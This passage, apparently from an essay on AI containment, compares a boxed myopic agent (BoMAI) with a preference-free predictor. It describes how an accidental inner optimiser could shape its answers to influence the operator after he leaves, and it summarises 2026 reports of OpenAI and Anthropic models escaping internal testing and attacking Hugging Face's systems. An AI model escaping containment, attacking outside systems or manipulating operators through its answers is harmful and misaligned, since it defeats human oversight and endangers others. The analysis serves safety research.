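Now suppose the operator asks his medical question to a predictor that training has left with no preferences about the consequences of its answers. It gives a 95% probability that he needs a doctor, even though he will then leave the room empty, because it gains nothing by keeping him there. It also has no reason to flatter him.

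If the room had a flaw, the myopic agent would have a reason to exploit it whenever something outside could raise its reward before the episode ended. The predictor would have no such reason, and would give the same answers with the door open. But the predictor's safety depends on whether its training worked, which is much harder to check than the room's walls, whereas BoMAI's goal is known because it is written into its algorithm.

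Boxing a predictor would therefore make sense too, but BoMAI's guarantee wouldn't apply, because the theorem covers an agent that cares only about the current episode. An inner optimiser that arose by accident during training might care about what happens next year, and it could use its answers to influence what the operator does after he opens the door and leaves. The room can't prevent this, because the answers are only useful if he takes them with him. Something would have to screen them first, which is the job of Scientist AI's guardrail.

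### Reports from 2026

Several reports in 2026 concerned how well companies can contain their most capable models. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out the attack. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reports that Anthropic's models had also escaped internal testing.

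O'Brien (2026) argues in *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?* that the incidents reveal flaws in how companies evaluate models, not that the models have gone rogue. That may be right about motives, since an agent that doesn't value freedom could still leave a test environment if something outside would help with its task. But flaws in the evaluation are also flaws in containment, so this reading offers little comfort to anyone who relies on containment.

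In November, more than two dozen sources told the news site Axios that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that employees of the two companies think some unreleased models are too dangerous to release. These are insiders' judgements rather than measurements, but they are consistent with the incidents in July.

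All of this evidence concerns agents, which developers have trained to complete tasks. It bears on whether a box can contain an AI, but we can learn very little from it about whether a system that only estimates probabilities would try to leave one. It also doesn't show that a sealed room like the one Cohen and colleagues propose would fail, because a test environment from which a model can reach another company's servers is much less isolated. But it counts against the companion paper's view that physical confinement is the part engineers already understand.

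Developers who planned to use a box as a second line of defence for a belief-only system should therefore trust the box less. In the example where the system has a 10% chance of having a hidden reason to leave, raising the chance that the box fails from 20% to 60% would triple the risk of an escape, from 2% to 6%. To bring the risk back to 2% without a better box, developers would have to reduce the chance of a hidden reason from 10% to about 3%.
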